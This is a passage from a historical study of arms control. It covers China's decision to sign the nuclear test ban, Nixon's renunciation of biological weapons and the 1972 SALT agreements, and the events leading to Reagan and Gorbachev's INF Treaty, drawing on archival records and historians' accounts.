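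The weapons laboratories and much of the military argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. China had tested far less than the United States, which was also spending heavily to keep its warheads reliable without tests and might one day build missile defences. The Foreign Ministry answered that signing would protect China's reputation as a responsible great power, help create the peaceful conditions its economy needed, and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador to the negotiations, made this case to military leaders. The political leaders eventually sided with the diplomats.

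They also gave the laboratories time. China carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its average rate, and some took place in summer months when it had never tested before. Its demands for peaceful explosions and its objections to inspection procedures slowed the talks. In June 1996 it announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it made the concessions that allowed negotiators to finish. When it announced that testing had ended, it included a long tribute to the scientists and soldiers of the weapons programme. China's leaders seem to have won their military's support partly by giving the programme this time, much as Kennedy had won the support of his Joint Chiefs with money and underground tests.

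Other countries had been pressing China throughout. Japan suspended grants to China in 1995, and people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested outside Chinese embassies about the effects of tests near their borders. The Chinese government said it ended testing partly in response to the appeal of the many states without nuclear weapons. China had demanded disarmament on behalf of such countries for decades, and would have found it awkward to block a treaty that nearly all of them wanted.

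Gill and Medeiros infer from Chinese leaders' repeated promises to conclude a treaty by the end of 1996 that, by 1993 or earlier, they had decided in principle to sign. If so, the Japanese sanctions came too late to cause the decision, though they may have affected when China stopped testing. Japan also left its loans in place, which were worth far more than the grants. Fear for China's reputation therefore explains more than economic pressure does.

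### New beliefs or new tactics

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston's 1996 article "Learning versus Adaptation" names two possible explanations for these decisions. Chinese leaders may have learned, meaning that they came to believe something new, such as that rivals can make each other safer by limiting their weapons. Or they may have adapted, keeping their old aim of building up China's power but finding that signing treaties now served it better than denouncing them.

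Much of the evidence fits adaptation. Beijing raised its conditions for joining talks on nuclear cuts as the superpowers came closer to meeting the old ones, and it carried out nuclear tests rapidly before accepting a ban. It may also have needed further tests less than outsiders thought. In 1999, an American congressional report alleged that China had stolen American warhead designs. China replied that its own scientists had mastered small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. On either account, China's leaders could be fairly confident in their weapons by 1996. Gill and Medeiros write that the Foreign Ministry won the argument by appealing to the national interest, and they find little sign that the leaders had adopted a more cooperative view of security.

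China's dealings with Iran support the same conclusion. In 1988 it privately promised the United States to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, but then helped Iran develop its own version. In 1997 it made promises on nuclear sales as Washington offered to activate a long-dormant agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that China's leaders mainly wanted better relations with the United States.

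The evidence for learning comes more from officials and experts than from the leaders. Zou Yunhua, a military officer and Zhu's assistant on arms control, attended the 1988 meeting with Panofsky and later spent time working with him in California. In 1994 she wrote that a comprehensive test ban was "an inevitable development", and she served in the Chinese delegation that negotiated it. The Foreign Ministry set up a department for arms control in 1997, when the rest of the ministry was shrinking. In 1998 military officers led the drafting of a public paper on defence policy, although the armed forces had long treated secrecy as part of deterrence. But Zou could have thought the test ban inevitable without thinking it desirable, and the defence paper revealed little that was new.

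*Social States*, Johnston's later book on China between 1980 and 2000, examines how Chinese diplomats changed when they took part in international security bodies. Some of the change came from mimicking, as newcomers copied the procedures of those around them, and some came from persuasion, which is learning in the full sense. Johnston also describes social influence, in which people act as a group expects because they want its approval or fear its criticism, whether or not they have changed their minds. Social influence fits the test ban better than either of the original alternatives, because China's leaders gave up nuclear tests that their weapons scientists valued, largely for the sake of reputation, and apparently without changing their view of what nuclear weapons were for.

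Later evidence on whether China had learned is mixed. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes American experts who describe China as uninterested in limits on its own weapons or as a free rider on other countries' restraint. Wu Riqiang's *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) describes a Chinese tradition of arms control that puts military modernisation and secrecy first. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, but like the United States it has not ratified the test ban. In a 2025 government paper, its first on arms control in twenty years, China still supported the treaty but refused to cut its own arsenal, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that the same paper has a full chapter on emerging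 fields, including outer space, cyberspace and AI.

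## Nixon, biological weapons and limits on missiles, 1969–1972

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. In May 1972, after two and a half years of talks, he signed two agreements in Moscow that limited long-range missiles and the defences against them. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, managed both decisions. Neither policy was an obvious choice for Nixon, who had courted conservative voters in 1968 by promising to restore American nuclear superiority.

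### The review of 1969

The US Army had been developing biological weapons, which spread disease, since the Second World War. It did this work mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and its stocks included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. Chemical weapons such as nerve gas were a separate technology, but officials grouped the two as "CBW". The Vietnam War, in which American forces were using tear gas and herbicides, had increased public criticism of both.

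On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Kissinger for an immediate study because he expected the criticism to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), a collection of declassified documents. Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May he told the departments to examine the threat, the usefulness of the weapons, the research programme and whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

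Laird's own department then held up the study, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. The State Department's official summaries, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, record that Laird wrote on one memorandum that he was "most interested in it" and wanted officials to consult him as they drafted. In the State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, Kissinger's staff concluded that the government had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. Nixon therefore had a weapons programme but no settled doctrine to overturn.

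The first draft of the study listed 11 issues. At the end of October Kissinger's review group told the drafters to sort them under three headings: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol with its consequences for tear gas and herbicides. The minutes (Nixon Library, 2019) also show that the group wanted a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. Laird had already told his staff to stop using the term CBW because it lumped two different programmes together.

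Officials' decision to treat biological weapons separately from chemical ones probably did as much as any argument to make the renunciation possible. The armed forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and they wanted nerve gas to deter a Soviet chemical attack. The separation let Nixon renounce biological weapons without giving up these chemicals.

By then most of Nixon's advisers favoured renouncing offensive biological weapons. The President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. He wanted the decision widely publicised to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. Laird wanted to keep only defensive research and enough testing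 to guard against surprises, and State Department officials advised William Rogers, the Secretary of State, to support him.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option. They could argue that an enemy is less likely to use germs against a country that can reply in kind. They also disliked the precedent a ban would set. But they had much less leverage than in 1963, when Kennedy needed their testimony to get the test ban through the Senate. Nixon could stop a weapons programme without a Senate vote, and the Secretary of Defense, the Chiefs' civilian superior, had asked for the review.

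### A cheap weapon that others could copy

That critic was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for an experiment that showed how DNA copies itself. He had opposed biological weapons since 1963, when he spent a summer working for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick. He asked his guide, a colonel, about a seven-storey building with false windows. The colonel said it produced anthrax spores, which would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalled in a Statecraft interview, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, that he realised the United States should never want to bring a "super cheap strategic weapon" into the world.

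The United States could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons, so germs added little to its power. Many countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal could grow bacteria, and if the Americans perfected biological weapons, they would show those countries that such weapons worked. A leader with no interest in disarmament could accept this argument, since it was about keeping an advantage. Nixon seems to have agreed at least that germs added little to American power. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, later recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

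The argument held even if the weapons worked. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says Nixon ended the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years. A retired general who had run the programme claimed in 1964 that spraying the Soviet Union with the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a debilitating fever, could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Biological weapons had little military use for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but Meselson wanted nobody to develop them because they might have been very useful to a country with none.

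Meselson's own influence on the decision is harder to judge. He knew Kissinger from Harvard and promised him some papers when they ran into each other at Boston airport. One of them, from September 1969, concerned the Geneva Protocol, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger told him it had made a big impression on Nixon. Other outsiders were writing to Kissinger. According to a letter of 25 August in the Meselson CBW Archive (1969), a group had met to discuss the review and wanted thorough study and debate before the administration took a public position.

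In the interview, given when he was 94, Meselson described Kissinger as already a good friend by 1969, but he was more reserved in his letters from the time. The day after Nixon's announcement, Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger about a New York Times report that called them close friends and neighbours. He said he would be glad if it were true but did not even know where Kissinger had lived. He may only have been sparing Kissinger embarrassment. In any case, Laird, DuBridge and the State Department all supported the renunciation by November, so it would probably have happened without Meselson.

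Meselson's influence is easier to see in a smaller decision about toxins, which are poisons that living things make but chemists can often synthesise. Officials disagreed about whether Nixon's announcement covered them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them and the State Department wanted to give them up. Kissinger offered Nixon a compromise that would have banned toxins made by living organisms but allowed synthetic ones. In February 1970 Nixon chose a complete ban, which Meselson had recommended in a paper the month before.

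According to Meselson, Kissinger telephoned a mutual friend that evening to find a copy of the paper. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on the President's credibility had mattered to Nixon. That section quoted a newspaper editorial that mocked the idea of renouncing one horror and keeping botulism. The toxin stocks were small: 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another toxin meant to make soldiers ill. The Chiefs thought only the second toxin was worth more research. If his account is right, Meselson's argument about credibility changed Nixon's decision on a matter of little military importance.

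### The renunciation and the convention

Nixon announced his main decision on 25 November 1969. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Kissinger recorded that the United States would give up both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limit its programme to defensive research. This could still include any study of "offensive aspects" needed to design defences. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and he excluded tear gas and herbicides from his promises about chemical warfare. He also backed the aims of a treaty against biological warfare that Britain had proposed in August.

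The next day Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff on the president's recent successes. Kissinger was to say that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved them because Johnson lacked the confidence of the public and of foreign leaders. Nixon thought this would give "our house liberals something to think about". But neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision on biological weapons in his memoirs. Nixon had given up a weapon that the country did not need and got credit for it. Like Truman, he had no record of opposing such a ban, so his decision is weak evidence of a change of course.

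The Soviet government had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty did not create an inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

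### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it concealed much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly developed medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that Meselson found plausible for some years. After the Cold War he led a team of scientists to the city, and they traced the deaths to a plume of spores from the plant.

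Western governments learned the programme's size in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had been breaking the convention since it came into force.

The United States had not fully followed Nixon's order either. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks revelations like this probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme, though its expansion had already begun. They may have hardened Soviet suspicions. The retired general's claims also gave the Soviets reason for suspicion, and they knew that some American defensive research was still secret. Without inspections, the American government had no way to convince them that it had given up biological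 weapons.

Nixon probably gave up little by promising to destroy American biological weapons before negotiating. He could no longer offer to destroy them in exchange for inspections, but Soviet leaders were very unlikely to have opened their laboratories in such a trade. They had never agreed to more than a handful of inspections of nuclear test sites, and they did not much fear the American weapons. Keeping the American programme would not have stopped the Soviet one, since the two had already existed side by side for decades. The United States could also still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

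It was therefore reasonable for the United States to give up biological weapons first, because it would be about as safe even if the Soviets cheated. Its decision did not make the Soviets give up theirs, and a country that depended on Soviet restraint would have been taking a much greater risk. The lack of inspections harmed the people of Sverdlovsk more than it harmed Americans.

Diplomats later tried to add verification to the convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft. American officials doubted that inspectors would catch cheats, and worried that inspections would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. Meselson thinks the drug industry's trade association opposed inspections without asking its members. The head of the drug company Merck told him over lunch that he would have welcomed inspections, though this was one executive's opinion, given after the talks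 had collapsed.

### Missile defence survives by one vote

Nixon did not think he could risk a similar gesture on missiles. The Soviet Union was building long-range missiles rapidly, while the number of American ones had stopped growing. He wrote to Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap", and he wanted as many American programmes as possible under way so he would have something to trade.

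The most important of these was an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would use radars and interceptor rockets to destroy incoming warheads. Johnson had wanted to negotiate limits on such systems because he feared an expensive arms race, in which each side could answer better defences with more missiles. The Soviets agreed to talks too late for him to hold them, and Nixon inherited the offer.

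In March 1969 Laird proposed an anti-missile system called Safeguard, with a dozen sites across the country. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce much better defences than the Soviets could build. Rogers and Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that any deployment would upset the balance with the Soviet Union and wanted to stop construction at once.

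Many senators also objected to Safeguard, some because they thought it would not work and others because of its cost. Anger over Vietnam had turned into a wider revolt against military spending. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on money for the first phase, which covered only two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote in favour. Nixon had hoped to enter the negotiations with a strong programme, but he nearly lost it before they began.

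The vote changed the Pentagon's position on a treaty. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Laird and Packard had insisted that any agreement allow all twelve sites. By the autumn of 1969 they expected Congress to pay for only two, and began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to the same number. This brought them into line with Rogers and Smith, who wanted few sites or none for different reasons.

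### Kissinger and Dobrynin

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT, opened in Helsinki in November 1969, with Smith leading the American delegation. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two ABM bases on each side, and the Soviets immediately accepted low limits in principle. The two governments then deadlocked over offensive missiles. The Soviets mainly wanted to stop American missile defences, but Nixon would not limit those defences unless the Soviets also limited their missile build-up.

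Kissinger had meanwhile been meeting Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, in private since early 1969. This back channel bypassed the official negotiators. At first Nixon and Kissinger hoped to use the prospect of arms talks to get Moscow to put pressure on North Vietnam. This failed, as did bombing, operations in Cambodia and a secret alert of American nuclear forces, and by late 1970 approaches to China had also stalled. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the White House then sped up the arms talks because it needed a breakthrough on something.

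Between January and May 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin settled what the official delegations would negotiate. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would conclude a treaty on ABM systems together with "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The Soviets had therefore agreed to link the two subjects, and the Americans had accepted partial limits on offensive weapons.

The back channel suited Nixon because his officials were leaking against one another, and because it gave the White House the credit. But Kissinger was bargaining without the government's specialists, and Rogers and Smith learned of the deal only shortly before the announcement. Kissinger had left it unclear whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines, and had to return to the question with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, on a secret visit to Moscow in April 1972. The Soviets had accepted the central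 bargain on missile defence in principle in the official talks, a year before Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock.

### What the agreements limited

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement on Strategic Offensive Arms in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty had no end date, while the Interim Agreement was to last five years.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
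|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2, with up to 100 interceptors at each | The same |
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656, or 710 if it retired older launchers | 740, or 950 if it retired older launchers |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |
| Long-range bombers | No limit | No limit |

In 1974 the two governments reduced the ABM sites to one each.

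The United States and the Soviet Union could check the limits on missiles with satellites, because missile silos, submarines and large radars are visible from above. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification. Satellites could not have monitored germ laboratories, which look like other buildings from space. Nixon had never put much faith in getting inspectors into the Soviet Union. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* on the talks, he treats on-site inspection as a bargaining chip, telling his officials to raise it "and if you give it away get something for it".

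The table shows that the Soviets could have 2,358 launchers before any replacements, compared with 1,710 for the Americans. But the Americans were putting several warheads on each missile and could aim each one at a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, gave the Americans a large lead in warheads, which the Interim Agreement did nothing to reduce. The administration expected to have about 3,200 of them when the agreement expired in 1977.

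Both governments had proposed restricting MIRVs in 1970, each on terms that suited itself. The Americans, who had already tested theirs, offered to ban further tests and deployment but insisted on inspections. The Soviets, who had not, offered to ban production and deployment but wanted to allow testing. Neither proposal was adopted. Krepon (2021) writes that the Pentagon and the Soviet General Staff would not have accepted limits on such advances, and that the arms race continued as before.

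If the aim was to make a first strike less tempting, MIRVs were a serious omission. When each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile to destroy one of the enemy's. A missile with several accurate warheads might destroy several missiles in their silos, so whoever fires first gains more. In 1985 the strategist Thomas Schelling complained that since the early 1970s negotiators had argued over numbers and neglected this kind of technology.

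The Senate approved the ABM Treaty with only two votes against, but the Interim Agreement met more resistance in Congress. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who had supported Nixon on defence, thought the President had conceded too much. He persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels of strategic weapons than the Soviet Union. Laird made his support conditional on new weapons, and the administration went ahead with the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and studies for a new land-based missile. Kennedy had also agreed to safeguards to win support for the test ban treaty, but Nixon's weapons programmes cost more.

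### Why Nixon signed

In the traditional account, the superpowers signed because both wanted stability, and they limited defences so that each could still retaliate. Nixon encouraged this view after returning from Moscow, when he told Congress that the agreements reduced fear "by reducing the causes of fear". Historians who have since worked in the archives have found other motives.

Cameron emphasises pressure at home. Nixon privately shared many of Jackson's doubts, but he did not believe Congress would pay for enough new weapons to match the Soviet build-up. A few weeks before the signing he said that "the real question is whether the Americans give a damn anymore". He also believed that only American strength kept the world from becoming communist. Krepon similarly calls Nixon and Kissinger "deeply ambivalent" about the ABM Treaty and thinks they had no alternative.

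Maurer gives more weight to the search for advantage, especially in the Pentagon. In the summer of 1970, the Senate seemed more willing to pay for ABM sites that defended missile fields. Laird and Packard regretted the American offer of equal limits, which the Soviets had already accepted, and in 1971 they wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. Later they proposed putting short-range interceptors beside each American missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviets kept their single site around Moscow.

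These shifts are the best evidence against the traditional account, at least for the Pentagon. Laird and Packard changed their proposals as the prospects for funding changed. Someone who thinks missile defences are dangerous in themselves has no reason to want more of them when Congress becomes more generous. Both men also preferred a treaty that allowed some testing, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify. They accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own options open.

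For Nixon himself, the evidence supports Cameron's account more. Nixon and Kissinger rejected the demand for a larger American share because they thought the Soviets would never agree to it, so by then Nixon wanted an agreement more than an edge in missile defence. The timing also fits, since Kissinger and Dobrynin made their progress just after Nixon's other initiatives had stalled.

Domestic pressure explains only part of what Nixon did. A treaty on missile defences alone, which the Soviets would gladly have signed, would have given him a success to show voters, but he held out for limits on Soviet missiles as well. Kissinger had already argued that a treaty would serve the national interest by combining stability with advantage. In a memorandum of May 1969, before the Senate vote, he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". After Congress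 made an edge in missile defence unattainable, Nixon looked for one in warheads.

Much less is known about Brezhnev's reasons. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Cameron cites, thinks the Soviet government wanted to turn its growing military power into diplomatic standing. A treaty that treated the two countries as equals would have given it that standing whether or not Brezhnev accepted American ideas about stability.

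The United States completed only one ABM site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The Pentagon and Kissinger's staff had insisted on a withdrawal clause like the one in the test ban, against the wishes of Smith's side and the Soviet delegation. President George W. Bush used that clause to leave the ABM treaty in 2002.

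## Reagan, Gorbachev and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1981–1988

On 8 December 1987 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It abolished their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and was the first treaty between the two countries to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons. It also let each side inspect the other's missile bases, which earlier Soviet leaders would not have allowed. Reagan had attacked the arms agreements of the 1970s, and historians still disagree about whether he changed his mind or simply found a Soviet leader who would accept what he had always wanted.

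### A hawk who hated nuclear weapons

Before he became President in January 1981, Reagan belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that had led the opposition to President Jimmy Carter's arms control policy. The historian Lawrence Wittner notes in Boston Review that by that November, 32 of its members, including Reagan, were in the new administration. One of them, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told the press he did not believe treaties with the Soviets would produce a safer world.

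Reagan also had a horror of nuclear war. In 1979 he visited the underground headquarters in Colorado that watches for missile attacks. Hunt and Reynolds write in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988* that its commander admitted one large Soviet missile would destroy the place, and that he could give an American city at most ten to fifteen minutes' warning. Reagan was appalled that the country had spent so much and still could not stop a single missile. Many of his advisers believed he would never order a nuclear strike. Yet he wanted a large military build-up, partly to put pressure on the Soviet economy.

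Reagan therefore only partly fits the definition of a pragmatic leader. He judged particular treaties by what they did for American strength, but he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before he took office.

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to respond by deploying American cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles, and to offer talks at the same time. In his first proposal, on 18 November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviets dismantled theirs. Under this "zero option", Moscow would give up about 1,100 missiles in exchange for a promise not to deploy weapons that the Americans had not yet built, and it refused.

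Officials later disagreed about whether anyone had wanted Moscow to accept the offer. Thomas Graham, then a senior arms control official, said the government made it to ensure that the talks failed and the deployments went ahead. Perle, who devised it, remembered having trouble persuading Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who wanted the missiles in Europe and feared that the Soviets would say yes. Hunt and Reynolds think Reagan was sincere. As long as Moscow kept refusing, people who wanted opposite results could support the same proposal.

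Reagan did not always insist on the zero option. His negotiator on these missiles was Paul Nitze, who had opposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests thirty years earlier. During a walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart in 1982, Nitze suggested giving up the Pershings in return for fewer SS-20s, but the proposal led to no agreement. By March 1983 George Shultz, the Secretary of State, had persuaded Reagan to set the zero option aside and propose equal numbers of missiles, which the Soviets also rejected.

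### The alarms of 1983

On 8 March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelical Christians. On 23 March he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on space-based weapons that would shoot down ballistic missiles and eventually make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Reagan saw SDI as a way to abolish nuclear weapons, but Soviet leaders saw a possible preparation for attack, since it might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike.

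In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for ordering nuclear strikes in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In its scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany, and NATO fired nuclear weapons at cities in eastern Europe as a warning before launching an all-out attack.

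The claim that this exercise nearly started a real war comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November had reported an alert at American bases, and that his superiors feared the exercise was cover for a first strike. Some Soviet air and missile units in Europe did raise their readiness. In 1990 an advisory board that reviewed the evidence for the US President concluded that American actions might have put relations "on a hair trigger", but admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

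Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used East German, Czechoslovak and other Warsaw Pact records to dispute this. The Soviet Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and talked mostly about domestic business. Gorbachev, who was a member, said the exercise never came to its attention. The KGB's project for detecting a surprise attack, which supposedly raised the alarm, was still at the research stage. Most tellingly, the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which commanders would hardly have done if they expected a disguised attack.

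Some of this is open to challenge, since the KGB's archives remain closed and retired Soviet officers may not have wanted to admit to a panic. Even the dates have caused argument, and a letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) uses an American Air Force report to correct a historian who had the exercise starting on 2 November. American analysts conceded, in an assessment published by the National Security Archive, that they did not know what would convince Moscow that a strike was imminent. Still, Miles makes a strong case that the top Soviet leaders were not close to war.

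### Did fear change Reagan's mind?

Reagan could have been frightened by Able Archer even if the Soviet leaders were not. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that the events of that autumn turned him from confrontation to conciliation, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power.

Reagan's diary gives this argument some support. On 10 October he watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet nuclear weapons destroy Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote in that day's *Diary Entry* (1983) that it left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans saw the broadcast, according to a note beside his *Diary Entry* for 20 November (1983). In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November (1983), a week after Able Archer, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He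 called a briefing that day on the American plan for nuclear war "a most sobering experience".

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding war and reducing arms, and he imagined an American couple and a Russian couple meeting and finding how much they had in common. Hunt and Reynolds write that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had shocked him into it.

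The timing makes that doubtful. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, later admitted that Washington had failed to grasp how anxious the Soviets were, and an American intelligence estimate from May 1984 still said that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. If Reagan's own agencies were not alarmed, it is unclear why he would have been in January 1984. According to the National Security Archive, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in 2009 that he and Reagan had discussed the Soviet reaction several times during a trip to Asia in November 1983. But McFarlane was speaking 26 years later, and Reagan's diary entry of 18 November does not mention the exercise.

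The diary also records reactions that do not suggest a conversion. In the 18 November entry, Reagan called *The Day After* "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to use the film to argue for continuing his existing policy. In October he had concluded that the country must keep a deterrent and make sure nuclear war never happened, as quoted in The National Interest's *In 1983, Nearly 100 Million American's Witnessed What a Nuclear War Would Look Like*. In his *Diary Entry* for 20 December (1983), he wrote that the Soviets were without question violating treaties.

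Reagan had shown an interest in negotiating before any of this. In April 1982 he said publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 17 January 1983, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he approved a directive on relations with the Soviet Union that had seeking agreements as one of its three aims. Even the "evil empire" speech called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* argues, against Fischer, that Reagan was more complicated than she suggests and had shown some flexibility before Gorbachev came to power. Jack Matlock, the White House Soviet specialist who drafted the January 1984 speech, recalled that the officials who recruited him some months earlier said the President had "decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets". If he remembered correctly, the decision probably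 came before Able Archer.

Reagan seems to have drawn a narrower lesson from fear than Fischer proposes. He already dreaded nuclear weapons, but he had assumed the Soviets knew the United States would never attack them. In his memoirs he wrote that he came to realise many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. This changed how he spoke to them more than what he offered them. The first American missiles still arrived in Europe on schedule, and the Soviets walked out of the Geneva talks on 23 November 1983, according to the page for Reagan's *Diary Entry* of that date.

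Reagan signed the INF Treaty before he changed his mind about the Soviet system. In May 1987, while his diplomats were negotiating the treaty, he told a conservative friend that he still believed he was dealing with an "evil empire". In May 1988, he said in Red Square that the phrase belonged to "another time, another era".

### Reagan's divided advisers

Reagan disliked settling quarrels among his advisers, so the quarrels went on for years. Weinberger, Perle and William Casey, the director of the CIA, distrusted any bargain with Moscow and refused to trade away SDI. Shultz wanted to combine military strength with negotiation, and would have used SDI as a bargaining chip. McFarlane and Matlock also favoured talks. After Reagan's re-election in November 1984, McFarlane wanted someone with enough authority to force the departments to decide, and Shultz took on Nitze, then 77, as his adviser.

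Nitze's main contribution was a plan that connected Reagan's two wishes, abolition and missile defence. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter from a biography of Nitze, summarises the paper he drafted for Shultz that December. Both countries would make deep cuts in nuclear weapons for ten years, then begin to rely more on non-nuclear defences, and finally eliminate nuclear weapons. Shultz presented the idea to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet Foreign Minister, in Geneva in January 1985, and the two agreed to start new talks.

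In February Nitze added tests for any missile defence. It would have to survive an attack and cost less to expand than the missiles the Soviets could build to overwhelm it. Supporters of SDI accused him of trying to kill the programme.

That autumn Weinberger's department argued that the ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed tests of space weapons based on new technology. Nitze came to think the legal case was good but that acting on it would alarm the allies. Reagan accepted Nitze's compromise, under which the United States claimed the right to run such tests but promised not to use it for the time being.

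Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons did not come from Nitze, who may not have shared it. In October 1984 Nitze told a colleague that an agreement that would serve American security was unlikely, and that talks were needed mainly to satisfy the public and the allies. Shultz knew that many officials thought Reagan's talk of abolition was only rhetoric. He told them that rhetoric repeated by important people "tends to wind up with an operational character", and he used Reagan's own words against Weinberger whenever he could.

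### Gorbachev and his advisers

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, aged 54. Military spending took perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the country's output, and he could not reform the economy without cutting that spending. He replaced Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had almost no experience of diplomacy, and took advice from critics of earlier policy. One of them, Anatoly Chernyaev, had written in 1982 that the country ought to, among other things, remove the SS-20s from Europe. Alexander Yakovlev, another adviser, told Gorbachev that Reagan wanted to be remembered as a great peacemaker.

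On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Weinberger called this a publicity stunt. Reagan also thought it was good propaganda, but he told his officials to answer that the United States shared the goal.

Three months later a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine exploded and spread fallout across Europe. "Just a puff and we can all feel what nuclear war would be like", Gorbachev told the Politburo. The accident made disarmament more urgent to him, and the clumsy attempt to hide it strengthened his case for openness. But he had already published his plan for abolition, and his main argument to his colleagues that October was about money. He warned that without compromise the country would be drawn into an arms race it was bound to lose.

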